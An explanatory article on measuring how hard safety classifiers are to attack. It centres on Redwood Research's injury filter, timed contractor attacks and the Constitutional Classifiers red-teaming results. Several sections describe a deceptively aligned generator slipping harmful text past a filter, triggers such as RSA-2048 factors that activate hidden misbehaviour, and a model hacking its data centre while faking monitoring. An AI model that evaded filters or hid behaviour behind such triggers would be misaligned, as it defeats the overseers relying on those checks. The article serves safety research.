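# Attack difficulty metrics for safety classifiers

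## Safety classifiers and what it means for one to be hard to attack

A safety classifier, or filter, is a model that scores how likely a piece of text is to be harmful. Developers place one around a language model, the generator, and the system blocks any text from the generator that scores above a fixed threshold. An attack difficulty metric measures how much effort an adversary needs to get a harmful text through. Such metrics are useful because ordinary error rates, which measure how a classifier does on the texts it happens to receive, are a poor guide to how it does when someone searches for its mistakes.

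Filters differ in what they score and when. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, described a filter that scores a single finished sentence of fiction. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described filters that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological and similar weapons. One of those filters rescores the answer at every token (a word or a piece of a word) and cuts the answer off as soon as a score passes the threshold. In both papers, the filter compares a score with a threshold that the developer chooses.

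### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A false negative is a harmful text that the classifier accepts, and a false positive is a harmless text that it blocks. Suppose people have labelled 10,000 texts from some generator by hand and found 200 harmful. The invented counts below are for one classifier at two settings of its threshold, which runs from 0 to 1.

| | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.01 |
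|---|---|---|
| Harmful, blocked | 170 | 198 |
| Harmful, accepted (false negatives) | 30 | 2 |
| Harmless, blocked (false positives) | 98 | 1,960 |
| Harmless, accepted | 9,702 | 7,840 |

The false negative rate, the share of harmful texts that the classifier accepts, falls from 15% (30 of 200) to 1%. The false positive rate, the share of harmless texts that it blocks, rises from 1% to 20%. The classifier is the same in both columns. A lower threshold blocks everything that the higher one blocked and more, so moving the threshold can reduce one error only by increasing the other. A threshold low enough to block everything has a false negative rate of zero but is useless. To reduce both errors at once, the developer needs a classifier that ranks texts better.

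How far a developer can lower the threshold depends on how much harm a false positive does. In a chat product, a false positive means refusing someone with a legitimate question, and developers keep such refusals rare. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds for Anthropic's next generation of filters to meet a set refusal rate. In early tests, that rate was 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of exchanges between users and chatbots. Their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. The filters of Sharma and colleagues had raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues thought high enough to limit the filters' use.

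### Drawing until the filter accepts

A false positive is much cheaper when nobody needs any particular output. The system can throw a blocked text away and ask the generator for another, and go on until the classifier accepts one. This is rejection sampling. If the classifier accepts a share *p* of the proposals for a given prompt, the system needs 1/*p* draws on average, so a filter that blocks half of everything merely doubles the work. Some prompts may yield nothing acceptable for a very long time, and Ziegler and colleagues therefore stopped after 100 draws and output nothing. (With *p* at 1%, a hundred draws in a row fail about 37% of the time.)

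The procedure has a side effect that matters for attacks. Write *h* for the share of the generator's proposals that are harmful on some prompt, *β* for the false negative rate and *α* for the false positive rate. The chance that the text which finally comes out is harmful is then

*hβ* / (*hβ* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *α*)).

With the right-hand column of the table and *h* at 2%, about 1 in 3,900 accepted completions is harmful. On a prompt where 80% of the proposals are harmful, this rises to about 1 in 21, even on the generous assumption that both error rates stay the same. The system keeps drawing until something passes, and on a bad prompt what passes is much more often a mistake. Buck Shlegeris (2021) similarly noted in *Redwood Research’s current project*, an informal account of the injury work while it was under way, that if the classifier has rejected 99 completions and accepts the hundredth,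 there is some reason to distrust the hundredth. He added that a system could use this by becoming stricter the more it has already rejected.

### When one failure is too many

Whether a failure rate of 1 in 3,900 is good depends on the consequences of a failure. For a spam filter it would be very good, because a failure only means that somebody reads an unwanted message, which the operator then adds to the training data. Ziegler and colleagues distinguish such low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and the goal is good average performance, from high-stakes settings, where a single failure could be catastrophic and what matters is the worst case.

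Their definition of a high-stakes setting combines a measure of average performance on the intended task with a notion of catastrophic failure that the system must avoid in deployment. They also assume that some oversight process can recognise a catastrophe in any text during training, but that this process is impractical to run on everything the system later produces. In their example, people might closely examine a few tens of thousands of outputs, but not hundreds of millions. If overseers could check every output before it was released, there would be no need for a classifier.

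The classifier is a fast approximation of a slow judgement. Shlegeris had two candidates in mind for the slow judgement: a person thinking about whether an output is obviously and egregiously bad, and an "amplified deliberation process", roughly a person with a lot of extra help in thinking. He wanted the classifier to be conservative, meaning that it may misjudge many harmless texts as long as it never passes a dangerous one and does not reject so much that the quality of the output suffers.

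Error rates and attack difficulty both depend on the assumption that overseers can tell whether a given text is harmful. If the overseers are systematically wrong, a classifier can imitate them perfectly, including their mistakes, and no measurement against their labels will reveal those mistakes.

### The injury filter

Ziegler and colleagues built a small version of this setting using fan fiction. The system receives three sentences of a story and has to add one more without introducing a physical injury to any character. The generator was GPT-Neo, a freely available language model that the team trained further on an archive of fan fiction. The classifier scored the three sentences and the new one together. The team chose injuries as a stand-in for catastrophe because people without special training can recognise them and because fairly small models can do the task acceptably. According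 to Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, the original aim was a system that, as far as the team could tell, never produced an injurious completion.

"Injury" needed a detailed definition. On the most natural reading of the text, the new sentence must introduce a new injury to a living person or animal, or reveal that an injury from the first three sentences is worse than a reader would have expected. The injury must have begun by the end of the sentence and be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death count, but damage to skeletons and robots does not. Shlegeris reports that the labellers asked about edge cases such as vampires and the Terminator. Two labellers disagreed on only 0.4% of ordinary test snippets, but on 10.2% of snippets that people had written to defeat the classifier, so the true label is least certain on the kind of text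 that an attack produces.

Ziegler and colleagues measured average performance by the quality of the text. Raters saw a filtered and an unfiltered continuation of the same story and chose the better one. A 50% win rate for the filtered text meant that the filter did no damage. The team then chose the lowest threshold at which they could be reasonably confident that the filtered text still won at least 48% of comparisons. If the system had output nothing after its hundred draws, that counted as a loss, so a filter could not do well by blocking everything. The resulting thresholds were very low, between 0.0017 and 0.0021 on a scale from 0 to 1.

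It is unclear how well a strict threshold would preserve quality on other tasks. Shlegeris pointed out that under 1% of random fan fiction excerpts are at all likely to continue with an injury, because most fiction is not fight scenes. A quality test on random excerpts therefore gives the filtered system mostly easy cases. On fight scenes, the same threshold could hurt quality much more. The published paper also leaves open whether the quality loss from such strict thresholds would be acceptable in open-ended generation.

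### Adversarial examples that are not small changes

In the context of the injury filter, an adversarial example is any harmful text that the classifier accepts and that somebody found on purpose. The term usually has a narrower meaning in image classification. OpenAI's introduction to the subject gives the usual example, in which an attacker adds a small, carefully calculated perturbation to a photograph of a panda and the classifier then labels it a gibbon with high confidence.

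Because the altered photograph is so close to the original, everyone can assume it still shows a panda, and no human has to check. A small edit to text doesn't guarantee that the meaning stays the same, since changing one word can make a harmless sentence harmful. An adversary who wants to get harmful text past a filter also has no reason to stay near any particular starting point.

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) defines the difference formally. Let *o*(*x*) be the label that a human gives to an image *x*, and *f*(*x*) the label that the classifier gives. An unrestricted adversarial example is any *x* for which *o*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*). A perturbation-based example must also lie within a small distance *ε* of some test image that has the same human label and that the classifier labels correctly. Every perturbation-based example is therefore also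 an unrestricted one, but not the reverse. For a safety filter, the only unrestricted examples of interest are harmful texts that score at or below the threshold. Harmless texts that the filter blocks also satisfy *o*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*), but they don't help the attacker.

Usage is not entirely settled. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people evaluate such attacks on images, criticizes the literature as imprecise and proposes a definition in which the attacker still starts with an image that the model classifies correctly, then transforms it. The injury filter's attackers had no such constraint. They could edit both the story and the sentence that followed it, and they could submit sentences that the generator would hardly ever have written, because they were taking the generator's place.

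Without a distance limit, somebody has to judge every attack. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a public contest between attackers and defenders of image classifiers, with the rules fixed in advance. The task was to tell birds from bicycles. Attackers would have complete access to the defender's code and trained model, and could submit any image. An attack would succeed if every human judge agreed that the image unambiguously showed one of the two and the model confidently answered the other. One such image would break the defence, and the first defence to stay unbroken for 90 days would win the large prize. A model could abstain when unsure, but it had to classify at least 80% of an ordinary set of images correctly, so that it could not win by always abstaining. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the paper, later proposed the injury project.

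### What a difficulty figure has to state

Ideally, one would measure how often a filter fails in deployment and show that the rate is close enough to zero. Ziegler and colleagues doubted that current techniques could prevent all failures, and noted that very low failure rates are hard to measure anyway. They proposed two substitutes. The first is the failure rate on a collection of texts that people wrote to make classifiers fail. Attackers could only submit texts that the classifier they were targeting accepted, so that classifier fails on 100% of its own collection, and this rate is informative only for other classifiers. The second is the difficulty of finding a new adversarial example with a particular style of attack, which the team measured in minutes of a contractor's time.

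An attack difficulty metric measures the resources a given attacker needs to get a safety classifier to accept one harmful text. Each result must specify the attacker, the unit and what counts as success. It must also include the classifier's false positive rate, because a classifier can stop every attack by blocking all text.

The definition of a successful attack changed during the injury project. At the stage Shlegeris described, the team did not count a miss if the generator also seemed not to understand that anybody had been hurt. In one story, priests aim deadly spells at a character and the continuation reads "A few did. And they were successful." The classifier passed it, but the team did not count this as a miss because smaller language models continued the story as though nothing bad had happened. In the published version, any injurious text that the classifier labels safe is a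 failure, so the same continuation would be a successful attack.

All three requirements matter in a test that Cunningham and colleagues ran on a two-stage filter, in which one classifier passes suspicious conversations to a second that uses more compute. Red-teamers, people whom the evaluator pays to make a system fail, looked for a single prompting strategy that would draw detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. The filter had about the same rate of serious breaches as an earlier single-stage design, 0.00878 per thousand queries against 0.00885, though these rates are based on only five breaches of the filter and two of the earlier design. The filter looked weaker when measured in hours, because the average time to a breach was 33 hours, less than for the earlier design. A breach meant answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model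 gives. If a breach had required answers to all eight, about as full as an unguarded model's, the count would have been zero instead of five. That zero applies to the participants in the paid programme. Expert red-teamers outside it, with automated tools and a lot of effort, did find universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most of the questions in a domain.

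## Why a human attacker can stand in for the generator

Ziegler and colleagues timed people attacking their injury filter, but in the system itself GPT-Neo writes the text, and nobody had trained it to get anything past a filter. Ziegler, the paper's first author, explained the substitution in an August 2022 interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety research podcast, AXRP, titled *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. The attacker pretends to be the generator and tries to "sneak something by this filter", and the metric is how hard that is.

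Ziegler had in mind a future generator that is deceptively aligned, meaning that it behaves well in training but has other aims and acts on them once deployed. The argument doesn't require believing that GPT-Neo was like this or that any particular later model will be. A developer can use it to decide what to measure if the filter is supposed to work even against such a generator.

### The argument in steps

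Ziegler gave his justification in a few sentences of conversation. Spelled out, with the assumptions that it needs, it runs roughly as follows.

1. The filter is there to stop harmful text from a generator that may be trying to get such text through.
2. A generator of that kind chooses what it writes, so its outputs so far are no guide to what it will write when it wants to cause harm.
3. The filter therefore has to block harmful text in general, including text that the generator has so far been very unlikely to produce.
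4. A person who may write any text, and who can see how the filter scores it, needs no more effort to find an accepted harmful text than the generator would.
5. People can tell whether the text they have found is harmful.
6. If some input makes the filter fail, a person can write that input down.
7. So if people need a lot of effort to beat the filter, the generator would too.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that the generator chooses what it writes. If testers draw a million completions from an ordinary statistical model and never see a certain kind of sentence, they have good evidence that such sentences will be rare in deployment, as long as the prompts stay similar. The same result is hardly any evidence if the generator is deceptively aligned, because a generator that was withholding those sentences would have produced the same completions. As Ziegler put it, "the generator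 can decide what is likely for the generator to output". Testing the filter only on the generator's usual outputs therefore assumes the good behaviour that the filter was supposed to make unnecessary.

The argument can hold even if the generator has no hidden aims. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, considers a main AI system and a helper model that developers use to keep it aligned. The main system is more likely to exploit the helper's mistakes if it has an incentive to, for instance if developers use the helper's output as the main system's training signal. It is less likely to if it is optimised for a goal that has little to do with the helper. GPT-Neo had no such incentive, because the Redwood team never trained it against the classifier. If they had rewarded it for every completion that the classifier accepted,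 training would have favoured any completion that got through, including those with injuries that the classifier missed, without any intention on GPT-Neo's part.

### Letting attackers write anything

The Redwood team let its attackers write any continuation they liked. It could have narrowed the task by having attackers choose only the opening of a story and try to induce the real generator to continue it with an injury that the classifier missed. It could also have let attackers write continuations by hand but kept only those that the generator might plausibly have written. Ziegler says the team considered such a check and decided against it.

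The conceptual reason, which follows from the argument above, is that a limit based on what the generator is likely to write is worthless if the generator can change what it is likely to write. In practice, the check would also have given the contractors another, somewhat confusing, rule to remember and slowed them down considerably. The team wanted the contractors' examples for training as well as measurement, and Ziegler thought that making the attacker's job a little easier would bring in more data that was still useful.

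Human attackers can reasonably edit the three opening sentences too, even though the generator writes only the fourth, because over a longer story the generator writes its own openings. Filan suggested a test in which the generator repeatedly adds a sentence and the three-sentence window moves forward by one, and somebody then checks the whole story for injuries. After three rounds, the generator has written everything in the window, and an adversarial generator could have used those rounds to steer the story towards a scene that the classifier handles badly.

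Ziegler thought the test was reasonable, though he expected GPT-Neo's stories to become safer and rather boring as they went on, because the filter would keep removing the violence. But he said that if a system steers on purpose, the steering is already unacceptable behaviour and the overseers should catch it. An injury classifier can't catch steering, because it only looks for injuries. Letting attackers rewrite the opening at least includes the scenes that such a generator might steer towards.

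This freedom means that some of the texts attackers find will be so odd that no generator would ever write them. Ziegler acknowledged that a developer could screen out some of those automatically. An attacker would then have to get past both the screen and the classifier, so a figure for the classifier alone would understate how hard the system is to beat. A screen that rejects whatever the generator rarely writes would also help if the generator's output suddenly changed, provided the developer sets the threshold for "rarely" beforehand and the generator can't alter it.

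In practice the attackers used only part of their freedom. In the timed evaluation they edited injurious snippets that the generator had written for randomly chosen stories. Filan worried that variations on existing violent text might cover less of the space of possible attacks than text written from scratch. Ziegler agreed that the contractors had probably not explored the space well, and said that they relied on a handful of strategies when there were almost certainly more. A generator that sampled other parts of the space might have defeated the classifier more easily than they did.

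### Whether people are as able as the generator

The contractors were far more capable than GPT-Neo. GPT-Neo had 2.7 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, and it often mentioned the teenage spy Alex Rider because of an early mistake in preparing its training data. A contractor understands what an injury is, can imply one without naming it, and can work out why the classifier missed the last one.

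But the argument is about future generators, which could be better attackers than the contractors. Ziegler said in the same interview that people want powerful AI systems to do things that people can't do themselves and may not even know how to evaluate. If a generator is better than the contractors at writing and at predicting how the classifier will react, it may need only a minute for an attack that takes them an afternoon. The human figure is then only an upper limit on the effort the generator needs, but a developer needs a lower limit to be reassured. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* treats the likelihood of an exploit as dependent on the main system's ability, including the computing resources it has for developing one. A figure from 2022 contractors therefore becomes a less useful guide as generators improve, even if the filter stays the same.

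The paper's own researchers were better at attacking the classifiers than the contractors were. With the same tool, they constructed more egregious examples that involved direct injuries, partly because they used different heuristics.

The human figure can also err in the opposite direction, making the filter look easier to beat on purpose than it is for some generators. Many of the contractors' successes depended on the classifier failing to understand something. In the most egregious example from a sample of ten against the first classifier, a character who says he is fine is told to look at his hand, and the line "It's your only one!" conveys the injury. A person sees at once that he has lost the other hand, but a small language model may not. A generator with the same gap in its understanding could write that line only by accident, because it wouldn't detect the injury and so couldn't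 choose the line as a way of doing harm.

Ziegler came to see this as a flaw in the task. He said most failures of the AI systems of the time happened because the systems were "too dumb", and such failures should become less common as systems improve. He worried about catastrophes that require competence, such as a system hacking the data centre it runs in and making the monitoring look fine while it accumulates power. A system is very unlikely to do that by accident. He wanted failures in future tasks to be unlikely to happen by accident too, so that researchers could learn something about misalignment from them and not just about reading comprehension.

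### Whether human effort tracks what is hard for a model

Even if a person and a model are about equally good at beating filters overall, different filters may be hard for each. A contractor with half an hour has to read the snippet, think of an idea and type it out, and loses interest over time. A model can draft thousands of variants in that time, but it may be worse at identifying which ones keep the intended meaning.

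To get more training data, the team had GPT-3, a larger language model from OpenAI, paraphrase adversarial examples that people had written, and kept only the paraphrases that the classifier accepted. The team easily collected 5 to 10 of these for each original. But labellers found an injury in only 21% of the 12,514 paraphrases that went into the training data, compared with 62% of the 4,904 training snippets that contractors had rewritten with the tool. The two sets had different starting points, so this is not a clean comparison of people with machines, but it suggests that GPT-3 had more trouble preserving the harm than getting past the classifier.

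Ranking two filters by how many minutes people need to beat them may give a different order than ranking them by how hard they are for a model to beat. Suppose one filter misses injuries that the text only implies, and another misses only injuries described in a few bizarre combinations of words. People would beat the first in minutes and might never beat the second. A program that tries word combinations and checks the filter's score might quickly find the second filter's weakness but make no progress on the first, because it can't tell an implied injury from no injury.

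### What the attacker can see

The contractors had much more information about the classifier than GPT-Neo did. They saw its continuous score, so they could tell whether an edit had brought a text closer to acceptance even if the filter would still have blocked it. Their tool also used the classifier's internals to highlight the words that most affected the score. GPT-Neo received no score and could not tell whether the filter had blocked its previous sentence. An attacker with more information should need less effort, so in this respect the human figure is a conservative estimate of the effort GPT-Neo would need.

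How long a human attacker can stand in for the generator depends on how developers build the system. If they train the generator with the classifier's score as its reward, training uses the same continuous score that the contractors saw, but for far more texts than they could write. The Redwood team also pointed out that a developer could build the classifier as an additional output of the generator's own network, so that the two share most of their computation and filtering adds little more. Such a generator could conceivably predict the verdict on a text before writing it, which no interface would let a contractor do.

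Human attackers have another advantage, which is that their failed attempts have no consequences. A contractor can try fifty drafts and discard forty-nine, but a deployed generator that did so would leave blocked texts in the logs, and if anyone was reading them, it could be taken out of deployment. For a generator that runs this risk, the time a contractor needs is again a conservative estimate of attack difficulty.

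### Recognising a successful attack

According to Ziegler, a main reason the team relied on people and made little use of automated attacks was that somebody had to confirm that each accepted text was harmful. If the team had had another model that could check this reliably, they should have used that model as the classifier.

People misjudge whether a snippet is injurious too, and attackers have a reason to count their own snippets as injurious. In the first round of attacks, contractors could submit a snippet if its score was low enough and they believed it was injurious. Labellers found an injury in only 46% of the 1,492 snippets that went into the training data. For the later timed evaluation, two other contractors judged each submission, with a third to break ties, and 84% of the snippets in that test set counted as injurious. Without these checks, some of the apparent successes would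 have been harmless sentences that the classifier was right to accept.

A second opinion is enough for judging a bruise or a lost hand, but not for a harm that nobody present can judge. Filan's example is Amazon hiring a robot as chief executive and having to reward it for decisions that are good for long-run profit. The people who hired it can't make those decisions themselves and can't be sure of their evaluations either. An attacker imitating that robot might get a disastrous plan accepted without realising it, or discard one as harmless. Hours per success then has no clear meaning, because nobody can count the successes. Ziegler treats judging such work, which researchers call scalable oversight, as a separate half of the alignment problem.

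### Failures that nobody can write down

A model might also fail only on inputs that its attackers can't produce. In an example from the injury paper, quoted in AXRP's transcript, an attacker inspects a model's weights and notices that it will misbehave whenever the SHA-256 hash of its input begins with 80 zero bits. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into 256 bits that look random, and nobody knows a much better way to get a particular pattern than trying texts one by one. The attacker therefore can't produce an input that makes the model fail, despite knowing exactly what the flaw is.

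The paper adds that such inputs are common enough to occur in a large deployment, but the numbers don't really support this. One text in 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, has such a hash. A deployment that processed a billion random texts per second would encounter one about every 38 million years. Requiring fewer zero bits wouldn't fix the example, because hashing a text takes far less computation than running a language model on it. An attacker who knew the condition could find a matching text with a tiny fraction of the computation that a deployment would use before encountering one by chance.

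The difficulty is more serious when an input that the attacker can't produce will eventually exist anyway. The Redwood team imagined a model that fails if it sees a valid Bitcoin blockchain (the public record of all Bitcoin transactions) long enough to suggest that the year is 2030. Each addition to the record takes an enormous amount of computation, so no attacker in 2022 could have forged one that long. By 2030 a real one would exist, and anyone could paste part of it into a prompt.

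*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an earlier post that builds on Paul Christiano's ideas, gives a similar example using RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. Nobody was able to find its factors when the post appeared, but checking a proposed pair takes a single multiplication. A deceptive model could therefore behave well until the factors appear in its input. The same trick works with any condition that is easier to check than to bring about, and the post suggests that the date alone might work.

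In these examples, the generator can't produce the trigger any more than a person can, so a human attacker is still a fair substitute for the generator. But the substitution leaves out the rest of the world, where part of the input also comes from. Contractors could attack a classifier with an RSA-2048 trigger indefinitely without success, so its difficulty score would be excellent, but it would start accepting harmful text the day somebody published the factors.

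Christiano's proposed remedy is to relax the attacker's task. In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary finds inputs on which a model fails, and the developer trains the model on them. In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary only has to describe a situation in which the model would fail, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". This description is called a pseudo-input. Christiano requires that it still be easy enough for a model to avoid behaving unacceptably on every pseudo-input, and that the adversary can easily find a pseudo-input on which the model behaves unacceptably, if one exists.

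These two demands pull against each other. If the adversary may describe anything, it can offer "an input that makes the model do something terrible", and no model can be acceptable on that, since the description already contains the verdict. Christiano's version therefore restricts which descriptions count. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* instead weights each description by how likely it is to come true. If *α* is a description, the chance of unacceptable behaviour in deployment is approximately the largest value, over all descriptions, of

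*P*(*α*) × *P*(unacceptable behaviour | *α*).

Suppose the overseers think there is a 10% chance that the factors will reach the model during deployment, and a 90% chance that it misbehaves if they do. The product is 9%, which is alarming even though nobody has seen the model fail. A description that already says the model misbehaves isn't a problem here, because it is very unlikely to come true for a well-behaved model.

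The second factor is the hard part. The overseers can't run the model on an input they don't have, so they must work out what it would do from its internal computation. The post therefore makes success depend on tools for inspecting that computation, and on whether those tools still work when the model is trying to deceive the overseers. Researchers have since tried a more mechanical version, latent adversarial training, in which the adversary changes the network's internal representation of an input without having to find a text that would cause the change. In both versions, the adversary no longer produces a text that a labeller can read, so there is no time-to-find-a-text to measure. A difficulty metric for pseudo-inputs would need a new definition of success, and would be only as good as the overseers' ability to judge a failure they can't observe.

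### A filter and a generator from the same model

The Redwood team argued that under certain conditions the generator shouldn't be a superior attacker. Suppose a developer trains both the filter and an adversarial policy from the same base model, a general language model before any specialised training. The policy is trained to write texts that the filter wrongly accepts. Both models have roughly the same knowledge, so if the policy can learn to produce a set of injurious texts reliably, the filter, given equivalent training data, should have been able to learn to recognise those texts as injurious and reject them. Ziegler and colleagues made the same argument another way: if a language model had knowledge that their best classifier lacked, there would be some way to extract it, and the result would be their new best classifier.

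Filan objected that a policy that searches for weaknesses also generates new texts for people to label, and those labels add information the original classifier never had. He asked why that wasn't a viable route. Ziegler conceded that the claim had perhaps been "a little bit overstated". He said a policy could be a good way to explore, because it would direct labellers to the regions where the classifier is probably wrong. But he maintained the narrower claim that one shouldn't be able to train a policy that reliably produces failures of the original classifier when starting from the same base model and without a lot of additional data.

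Filan and Ziegler then considered whether insight could replace data. Filan imagined somebody discovering that a pattern in layer 19 signals danger, even though the classifier's output doesn't reflect it. Ziegler replied that ordinary training might well have used the same pattern, since training adjusts the weights in whatever direction improves the output. To add something, the insight would have to point to an improvement that training can't reach by small steps, or come from comparing the model's computation with a more abstract understanding of the task. He said either might be possible.

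The narrower claim is plausible, but it offers less protection than it seems to because it rules out only reliable success. A policy that succeeds once in ten thousand attempts is not reliable, but in a high-stakes setting one success may be enough. The condition about equivalent data can also stop holding after deployment, if the generator keeps learning from which of its texts get through while the filter is not updated.

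The injury project didn't meet the condition about a common base model. Its classifier was a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a language model with 304 million parameters, while GPT-Neo was about nine times as large and had a different origin. The team did try to train a language model as an adversary. They had no automatic way to tell what was injurious, so they rewarded the model for texts on which two classifiers with somewhat different training data strongly disagreed. At least one classifier had to be wrong about such a text, but often the mistake was flagging a harmless sentence, which is of no use to an attacker. The texts also lacked variety. The team reported that this approach hadn't shown much promise, but they collected no rigorous data on it, so the attempt is weak evidence either way.

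### When the adversary is the user

In a chat product, the more familiar adversary is a user who wants something harmful and has to get it from the developer's model. This user controls the prompt but not the answer, so the text has to come from the real generator and pass the filter. This is close to the narrower task that the Redwood team rejected for its attackers, but the restriction is appropriate for malicious users because they really face it.

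The same filter can get very different difficulty figures under the two threat models. Suppose the injury filter's only flaw is that it accepts any injury written up as the minutes of a parish council. A contractor who stands in for the generator discovers this and writes an accepted sentence in 15 minutes. A user of the complete system has to get GPT-Neo to write such a sentence. Suppose it does so only once in 50,000 draws, even with the best story opening the user can think of. The system makes at most 100 draws per request, so a request succeeds at most once in 500 times. The actual rate is lower because the system stops at the first sentence the filter accepts. At a minute per request, the user needs more than eight hours on average.

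Both figures are correct, but the contractor's 15 minutes measure the filter alone, while the user's eight hours measure the filter together with GPT-Neo. If the developer replaces GPT-Neo with a model that can write in any style on request, the user may need only a few minutes. The contractor will still need 15, because the filter hasn't changed.

Standing in for the generator can also be harder than attacking as a user. Suppose an attacker who knows no chemistry is testing a filter for dangerous chemistry. Standing in for the generator, this person would have to write correct and dangerous instructions by hand, and would fail however weak the filter was. As a user, the same person could have a capable model write the instructions and would only have to get them past the filter. So the evaluator has to find a stand-in who knows at least as much about the subject as the generator does, though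 anyone would qualify if the subject were injuries.

Anthropic's red-teamers acted as users because they had to get their answers from a real model. That model would normally try to refuse, which gives the user a second obstacle besides the filter. A deceptively aligned generator would remove that obstacle and help look for the filter's mistakes, so we can't simply use the hours a red-teamer needs as a user to estimate the time needed in that case.

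## Timing human attackers against the injury filter

Researchers who build language datasets had timed people attacking models before the injury project. For Adversarial NLI, which Yixin Nie and colleagues released in 2019, crowd workers wrote sentences meant to fool a model that judges whether one statement follows from another. Other workers verified the results, and Nie's team reported how many tries and how much time each verified example took. Dynabench, which Douwe Kiela and colleagues described in 2021, is a platform for collecting examples in this way. These timings mainly show how much effort the data took to collect, whereas Ziegler and colleagues used attack times to measure how good a filter was.

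The team had a practical reason to look closely at effort. They point out that in most earlier projects, the task was hard enough for the model that people easily found its mistakes without help. But with the injury filter, contractors started to struggle after the first round of adversarial training. The team therefore built its highlighting tool, which also suggested replacement words, so there are timings both with and without it.

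### Four versions of the filter

The team compared four classifiers. They trained the baseline only on fan fiction snippets. For the second classifier, they added 1,492 snippets that contractors had written by hand to fool the classifier. For the third, they added 12,514 GPT-3 paraphrases of such snippets. For the fourth, they added 4,904 snippets that contractors had rewritten with the tool.

Because more data of any kind usually improves a classifier, the team trained all four classifiers on the same number of snippets, 166,210, removing a random fan fiction snippet for each adversarial one they added. Adversarial snippets made up about 11% of the final version's training data.

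A stricter filter is also harder to attack, so a fair comparison requires the four classifiers to block about the same share of harmless text. The baseline blocked 25.5% of harmless snippets, the two middle versions 27.0% and 27.8%, and the final classifier 24.5%. These rates are similar, and the final classifier's is lower than the baseline's, so if it was harder to beat, stricter filtering was not the reason.

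Two training runs on the same data can also produce classifiers with different weaknesses. The team trained 25 models for each of the four versions, with different learning rates and random starting points, and kept the one that missed the fewest injuries at a comparable strictness. Contractors attacked only these four models, so nobody knows how much the timings would have varied between models trained on the same data.

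### Fourteen days of timed attacks

In each task, a contractor edited an injurious snippet until the classifier accepted it, and the edited version still had to contain an injury. The snippets came from stories the team had set aside for testing.

Contractors differ in skill and get better with practice. If they had all attacked the baseline in the first week and the final classifier in the second, practice would have made the final classifier look easier to beat than it was. The team therefore assigned each contractor a random order of the four classifiers and moved them to the next one each day. The team collected data for 14 days so that every contractor would spend at least three days on each classifier. The contractors did not know which classifier they were attacking.

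Contractors spent about the same amount of time attacking each classifier. The team considered collecting the same number of snippets against each instead, but thought this could bias the result if some contractors were better against particular classifiers. Contractors also worked on one classifier for a whole day, which gave them time to learn its peculiarities, as a real adversary would.

To time the attacks, the team had contractors clock in before they started. Contractors could clock out by hand, and the website clocked them out automatically after five minutes of inactivity or when they closed the page. The clock therefore mostly recorded active editing and would have missed any time contractors spent thinking of ideas while clocked out.

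### The threshold that attackers had to beat

During training data collection, contractors could submit a snippet once its score fell below 5%, but the finished filters blocked everything that scored above roughly 0.2%. If the timed attacks had used the 5% limit, they would have measured how long it takes to beat a filter that the team didn't intend to use. For example, a snippet that scored 3% would have counted as a success even though the finished filter would have blocked it.

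Ziegler and colleagues explain in an appendix that contractors in the timed attacks had to get below the same strict threshold that each finished filter applied. The website rescaled the scores so that the target still appeared as 5%. This kept the task familiar, but the target was harder to reach than before.

Another appendix includes a log of one attack on the classifier from the first round of adversarial training. The score starts at 67% and falls to 27% after 8 minutes and 6.6% after 15. It first drops below 5% after 19 minutes, rises to 7.2% when the attacker rewrites part of the sentence by hand, and reaches 0.2% after 23 minutes. In this case the stricter limit added only about four minutes. The team chose the log as an illustration, so it may not be typical.

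The log also shows a problem with what counted as a success. In the original sentence, the narrator expects to search through a hundred bodies in a building. By the end, he is ready to go "tearing around like a hundred mummified rotting bodies" in a maze. It is no longer clear that there are any bodies or that anyone has been hurt.

### Minutes per confirmed success

Attack difficulty in this experiment is the total time that contractors spent on a classifier, divided by the number of successes that other contractors confirmed:

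difficulty = total minutes of attack / confirmed successes.

The time per successful attack includes all the time spent on snippets that led nowhere and on submissions that labellers judged harmless. Labellers confirmed 84% of submissions, so counting every submission as a success would have lowered the time per success by about 16% and made the filters look easier to beat.

Pooling everyone's time gives more weight to the better attackers than averaging each attacker's time per success. Suppose two contractors each work for ten hours, and one finds 60 adversarial examples while the other finds 10. They take 10 and 60 minutes per success, which averages to 35. The pooled figure is 1,200 minutes divided by 70 successes, or about 17 minutes. The pooled figure is probably the better choice for a safety filter, since slow attackers are less of a threat, but it is still higher than the best attacker's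 time, which here is 10 minutes.

The team reported these results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | Baseline classifier | Final classifier | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) | 2.0 times |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) | 2.2 times (1.5 to 3.5) |

Each version of the classifier took longer to beat than the one before, even though the two middle versions were not trained on any snippets made with the tool. Training on handwritten attacks and paraphrases therefore helped against a new kind of attack, although the same kind of people wrote the snippets, and the snippets involved the same kind of injury.

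The intervals come from bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the data at random, with repetition, and recomputing the figure each time to see how much it varies. The results without the tool are less precise because they come from a smaller experiment. If successes come independently and at a steady rate, about 25 successes, or less than 20 hours of work, would give an interval of 31 to 67 minutes. The interval of 24 to 29 minutes would need several hundred successes. By the same reasoning, the estimate of the doubling with the tool is fairly precise, with a range of roughly 1.8 to 2.3 times.

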